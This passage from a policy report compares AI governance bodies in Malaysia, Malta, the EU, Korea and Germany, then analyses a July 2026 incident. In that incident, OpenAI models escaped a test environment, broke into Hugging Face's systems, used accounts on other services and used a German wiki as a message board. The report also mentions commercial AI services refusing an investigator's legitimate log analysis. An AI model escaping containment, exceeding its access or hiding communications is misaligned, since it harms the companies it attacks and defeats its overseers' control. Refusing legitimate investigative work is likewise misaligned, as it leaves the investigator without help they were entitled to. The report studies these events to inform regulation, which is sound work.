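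AI Malaysia also lacks the Maltese unit's role inside government. The National Digital Department (Jabatan Digital Negara) instead advises public agencies on AI guidelines and ethics. The department says its AI team is the main point of reference for agencies and guides them from the first idea to the launch of a system.

### Malaysia's money, people and output

The office started with RM10 million, a little over $2 million. The 2026 budget gave it RM18.1 million, according to Bernama, or about 1.3% of the ministry's RM1.36 billion. That is probably less than the budget of Korea's AI Safety Institute, which can afford only six technical evaluators. The Malaysian office also had to cover policy, training and international work.

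AI Malaysia has apparently not published its staff numbers. Whyte, a journalist who interviewed Majid for a New Zealand news site, described him in 2024 as a "one-man band" with seven tasks. The tasks included a code of ethics, a regulatory framework, a study of AI's impact on government and a five-year action plan.

The office brought in more expertise through working groups. It chose members with backgrounds in technology, policy, ethics, security and education, according to the National AI Office's *NAIO Engages Stakeholders to Shape Malaysia's AI Landscape* (2025). More than 170 experts, some from abroad, attended the first meeting on 28 February 2025. A group that size can quickly give a tiny office a wide range of opinions, but its members have other jobs and cannot spend months on one investigation.

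The office also bought in expertise through MyDIGITAL Corporation, which advertised for a "delivery partner" to help write the action plan. In March 2026 the corporation invited bids to help develop the AI law. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, it asked for a multidisciplinary team to review existing laws, consult industry and civil society, help draft the bill and engage a qualified law firm. In August it also advertised a study of AI sandboxes.

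Hiring consultants for this work is reasonable for a law that a country drafts once. But the people who understand the reasons for the bill's provisions may leave when their contract ends, just as officials have to start applying it. Consultants may also advise companies that the law will regulate. The public notice mentions a non-disclosure agreement but no rule on such conflicts of interest, although the full tender documents may contain one.

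The office published the action plan in July 2026, about seven months after its original deadline. It also published a consultation paper on the AI bill that month. AI Malaysia's timeline lists no publications between the office's launch and the action plan, so it is hard to tell how many of its other tasks the office finished. The science ministry had issued the voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics three months before the office opened.

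### What the planned law would add

The bill would create a Central AI Authority with much stronger powers than AI Malaysia has now. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) divides its work into three functions:

- safety, including supervising risk assessments and supporting tests;
- investigation and enforcement, including finding out what caused an incident;
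- "enablement", such as training, guidance and sandboxes.

According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), another law firm, the authority could issue directions to reduce a risk and could delegate powers to existing regulators with enough legal authority and technical skill in their sectors. Developers and organisations that use AI would have a statutory duty of care and would have to report incidents, including near misses. The law firms' summaries mention no fines, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored a direction.

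The proposed risk categories could create a lot of work for a small authority. A system would be high-risk if it created a risk of harm without anyone intending it, and "harm" would include breaking any written law. Read literally, this definition could cover an ordinary chatbot that might infringe copyright or reveal personal data. If its developer also had to report every near miss, the authority could spend most of its time sorting reports. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the high-risk category to serious harm, or the authority could ask for detailed reports only above a certain severity.

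In October 2026, Gobind expected to present the bill early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The government has apparently not said whether AI Malaysia would become the Central AI Authority. If it did, one company would promote AI, test it and investigate those who build it. A separate authority would reduce the conflict between these roles, but Malaysia would have to find two sets of specialists.

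### Links to the EU and Korean bodies

No known official statement, cooperation agreement or staff exchange connects either unit with the AI Office or Korea's institute. The Maltese unit's official page cites the AI Act as a guide to its work but does not mention the AI Office. Malta has to apply the Act as an EU member, so the citation does not show that Malta copied the Office's structure.

Malaysia's bill would combine tasks that the EU and Korea give to different kinds of bodies, and its categories of "unacceptable" and "high" risk resemble the EU's. However, the bill would ban only systems developed or used with intent to cause harm, while the AI Act bans certain practices regardless of intent, including the use of most software that infers employees' emotions. MyDIGITAL Corporation asked its consultants for international comparisons, but its public notice named no countries. The drafters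 may well have studied the EU's law, but it is not clear what they took from it.

Malaysia has introduced a safety institute, MY-AISafe, as part of AI Malaysia. It is meant to give regulators and other organisations technical expertise, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. This role is close to the Korean institute's, but many countries now have such institutes, and AI Malaysia does not name a template. Gobind told parliament on 24 November that the government was still developing the institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

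### What a small unit can do well

A small central unit is most useful where one decision can serve many departments. If ten ministries want the same transcription tool, one good security assessment can replace ten, and the tenth ministry can see from a register that the other nine already use it. Standard contract clauses also save repeated work. These tasks need a few people who understand law, procurement and IT, and enough political support to make ministries cooperate. The Maltese unit's place in the Office of the Prime Minister should help it get that cooperation.

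Testing the leading models is much harder for a small unit. It requires computing power and specialists in several dangerous subjects, and testing before release also requires the developer's consent or a legal right of access. A handful of generalists can check whether a chatbot gives citizens correct answers about benefits, but they could not reliably find out whether the underlying model helps people make weapons.

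### Sharing tests with other countries

Malta already has a partner with legal powers in the EU AI Office, which can evaluate general-purpose models for the whole EU. The MDIA can ask the AI Office to act against a company under its supervision. Articles 69 and 84 of the AI Act also let national authorities call on the Scientific Panel's experts, possibly for a fee, and provide for EU testing facilities that can give them technical advice. These arrangements give Malta far more capacity than it could afford on its own, though the AI Office decides which models to examine first.

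Malaysia has no such authority above it, so it depends on agreements. It led the creation of the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which links Southeast Asian countries, and has taken on the network's secretariat. Khoo (2025), in *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*, lists the network's aims as safety research, responsible adoption and common standards. These could make results easier to compare across the region, but they do not provide a shared laboratory.

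An agreement with one experienced institute might produce tests sooner. Singapore's institute is the obvious candidate for Malaysia because it is nearby and already runs such tests. Singapore and Britain signed a cooperation agreement on AI safety in November 2024, and Singapore's institute later tested agents jointly with Korea's. Malaysia could join such an exercise with a small team and contribute test questions in Malay, and Malta could do the same in Maltese. Foreign institutes might otherwise neglect these languages.

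Borrowed results have limits, however. A partner may leave the models unnamed in its published results, as Singapore and Korea did, and would probably share the names in confidence only if the developer agreed. Malaysia would also need somebody to act on a bad result. Until Malaysia's law passes, AI Malaysia can warn ministries and the public about a dangerous model and ask the developer to fix it, but apparently cannot order a fix.

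## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: what each body could do

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) identified one as GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship, and described the other as an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

When the breach happened, the EU, Germany and Korea were at different stages of enforcing AI law. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. Germany named the Bundesnetzagentur as its authority for the AI Act on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's statement, and Germany's new institute opened only on 31 August. Korea's AI Basic Act was already in force, though the science ministry was mostly postponing inspections and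 fines.

The table shows who could act under the two AI laws. Article numbers for Seoul refer to the Korean Act, and all others refer to the EU Act.

| Question | Brussels, 21 July | Brussels, after 2 August | Seoul, both dates | Berlin, after 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom must the developer tell? | AI Office (Art. 55) | AI Office (Art. 55) | no known duty to report a single incident | AI Office (Art. 55) |
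| Who can demand records? | nobody | Commission (Art. 91) | ministry (Art. 40) | Commission |
| Who can test the model? | whoever OpenAI allows | Commission (Art. 92) | institute, by consent | institute, by consent |
| Who decides on a breach? | nobody | Commission | ministry (Art. 40) | Commission |
| Who can order a remedy or fine? | nobody | Commission (Arts. 93, 101) | ministry (Arts. 40, 43) | Commission |

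Only the EU's response is public in any detail, so for Seoul and Berlin the comparison rests almost entirely on legal powers.

### Who must be told, and how soon

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure is two days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a reporting template and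 stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

It is unclear when OpenAI's five days began. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that OpenAI learned of it only after that disclosure, but OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. If OpenAI first knew on 16 July, the five days ended on 21 July, the day it went public about the breach. If it knew earlier, it may have missed the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a reason to check whether it knew earlier, although OpenAI could have seen warning signs without knowing about a breach.

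Settling this would require a forensic analyst to work out from the logs what OpenAI's staff saw and when, and a lawyer to judge when a suspicion counts as awareness. The AI Office employs lawyers for such work. Its 2026 job advertisement asks for AI security specialists but has no separate profile for digital forensics, so the office might have to borrow an analyst from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

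The victim of an attack has separate reporting duties. Under EU data protection law, it must notify the data protection authority of a breach of personal data within 72 hours where feasible. Article 23 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires companies within its scope to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. In Germany, these NIS2 reports go to the BSI, one of the two agencies behind the new institute.

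If the models had broken into a German cloud company, the BSI might therefore have heard about it before the AI Office did. But the company's report would have lacked the most important fact, which model was responsible. Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it, and for five days the public did not know either. The main advantage of the EU's rule is that a developer's report can identify the model.

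Korea places a similar duty on victims through the Network Act, which gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hack. The AI Basic Act places weaker duties on developers. Article 32 requires developers of "high-performance" AI to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to send the ministry the results of their risk management. It sets no known deadline for reporting a particular incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Korea had passed its Act by then, but it was not yet in force.

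### Who can demand the records

HSF Kramer expects any investigation to focus on which safeguards were in place during the test, and why. OpenAI had switched some off to measure what the models could do, so an investigator would want to know who authorised this, how the company had tested the containment and who was monitoring the models.

Before 2 August the Commission could only ask for such records. Its spokesman made a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos in the spring when, according to IAPP, he promised that the Commission would get access to the model, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission can now demand records under Article 91, including records of what happened in July.

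Korea's science ministry can demand documents or send inspectors under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act if it suspects a violation of certain duties or receives a complaint. The AI Safety Institute has no such powers. The ministry would first have to show that the Act applies, because Article 4 covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It could argue that Korean developers rely on Hugging Face, but the breach affected a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

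The German institute has no such power either. The Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Commission to act under Article 88 only when it needs this for its own supervision. The BSI has powers over companies covered by German cybersecurity law, which are unlikely to include an American company's research laboratory.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face reconstructed a log with more than 17,000 entries. At one minute per entry, an analyst who obtained the log would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read it.

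Hugging Face used AI to speed this up, but the leading commercial services blocked its requests to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own servers instead. A public investigator could easily have the same problem, and would also have to keep the evidence confidential. It would therefore need engineers who can run a capable model in-house, and enough computing power. Korea's institute has five suitable servers, which may be enough for reading logs even if they are too few for testing the largest models.

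### Who can test the models

The Commission could now test GPT-5.6 Sol under Article 92, but testing the prototype would be harder. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its researchers' access, so the Commission would need the company to restore it. OpenAI could also object that the Act does not cover a model it never put on the market.

The work requires specialists in hacking and loss of control, and engineers who can build a test environment that a model cannot escape. The AI Office has some of these experts in its safety unit and can appoint others. METR and Redwood Research, American organisations that study the behaviour of advanced models, are obvious candidates because OpenAI engaged them to assess this incident. They know the case well, but the Commission would have to examine their ties to OpenAI first.

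The six technical evaluators at Korea's AI Safety Institute already test models' hacking abilities, but the institute's agreement with OpenAI gives them no right to see a prototype. The German institute could probably borrow hacking specialists from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, but it is not clear that either of the institute's parent agencies employs specialists in loss of control.

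The British institute was better informed than the other bodies. OpenAI's statement cites a British evaluation which found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. At least one government body had therefore examined this ability through voluntary cooperation. Its work did not prevent the breach, but it would have given investigators a good starting point.

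### Who decides whether a law was broken

The Commission decides whether OpenAI broke the AI Act's rules for models. The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the exemption covers this case. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably did not have to be reported, because Article 55 applies to models on the market and this was an internal test of an unreleased model. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take the opposite view of this breach but warn that developers may not have to report future ones.

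Küsters' argument is strongest for the prototype. OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale, and distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. If Sol played a substantial part, the Commission could base its case on Sol. However, The Next Web reports that OpenAI considered the prototype mainly responsible.

Another argument against the exemption is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026) points out, and the models reached Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data. OpenAI had meant to keep its models contained, so their escape fits that definition badly.

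The exemption might no longer apply if OpenAI's employees were already using the prototype for ordinary work. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company, but acknowledges that the rules on internal use of general-purpose models remain uncertain.

Even without the exemption, the breach would have to count as a "serious incident", and HSF Kramer says that depends on its consequences. OpenAI has reported that its models also used accounts on four other services during the incident. It has not said publicly whether any of those services is European.

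To resolve these points, lawyers need an engineer to establish what each model did and who else at OpenAI was using it. The AI Office can put lawyers and engineers on one case team. In Korea, the ministry has the legal role and would have to borrow engineers from the institute. The ministry would also need an estimate of the computing power used in training, to see whether the safety duties for high-performance AI apply.

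Germany's institute can advise on the technical facts but cannot decide whether OpenAI broke the AI Act. German prosecutors might have a role if the agents had attacked a system in Germany, but criminal law is poorly suited to an attack that no person intended. HSF Kramer describes this problem under British law, where courts have not yet tested how a requirement of knowledge or intent applies to somebody running an autonomous agent. None of the three bodies appears to recruit criminal lawyers.

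### Who can order a remedy or a fine

On 21 July, nobody could use the AI Act to order OpenAI to change anything. The Commission can now request safeguards or restrictions under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101.

A fine for the July events alone would still be difficult. Article 101 did not apply at the time, so OpenAI could argue that the penalty was retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or a misleading answer to its October request.

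OpenAI has already taken some of the steps that a regulator might have ordered. It deactivated the prototype, tightened controls on its research infrastructure, which it said would slow its work, and promised stronger protections during evaluations. The Commission could accept such promises as binding commitments, but its engineers would need to check that the measures work. Küsters argues that closing one vulnerability is no longer enough, because a model may find another way back to the same behaviour. So a proper check would require repeated tests as well as a list of repairs.

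The AI Office has a few people who can do this. Korea's ministry could order a correction under Article 40 and fine a company that ignored it under Article 43, but it would need the institute to test the result. The breach has no known victims in Korea, so it would probably not qualify for the exception to the grace period either. The institute in Berlin could recommend a remedy and leave the order to the Commission.

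### What the bodies did

Italian MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, The Next Web reported in July. But on 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). They said Anthropic, which had just disclosed a similar incident, had done the same.

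Both accounts could be true. The EU may have first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's post on 16 July, and OpenAI could then have told the Commission about its role before issuing its statement on 21 July. Benifei may also have meant that Parliament and the public had to rely on a blog post. The Commission has not published the date of OpenAI's message or said whether it was a formal report under Article 55. Benifei's complaint is therefore fair as criticism of how little outsiders can check, but it does not prove that OpenAI failed to inform the Commission.

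The officials said in July that they might follow up formally, and the Commission did so in October with requests for information. In late August, about six weeks before the Commission's action became public, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, according to Axios.

OpenAI filed a report about the German-language wiki that its agents had used as a message board. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that it had filed none about another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so OpenAI did not necessarily violate it by not reporting RubyGems.

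Korea's ministry and institute have apparently published no response to the Hugging Face breach. Kim Myung-joo's proposals on agents' logs and accidents abroad would help in a case like this, but he is not known to have made them in response to the breach. Neither the first staff of Germany's institute nor the EU AI Office has said whether their contacts in early August covered the breach.

The breach has also started a debate in Brussels about whether to change the law. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who leads Parliament's AI working group with Benifei, told Euronews (2026) that the Act already allows the Commission to counter the risks of AI agents, but that the AI Office needs more staff and resources. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code of Practice or in separate guidance, how developers should report serious incidents that happen during testing. He compares this with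 aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.
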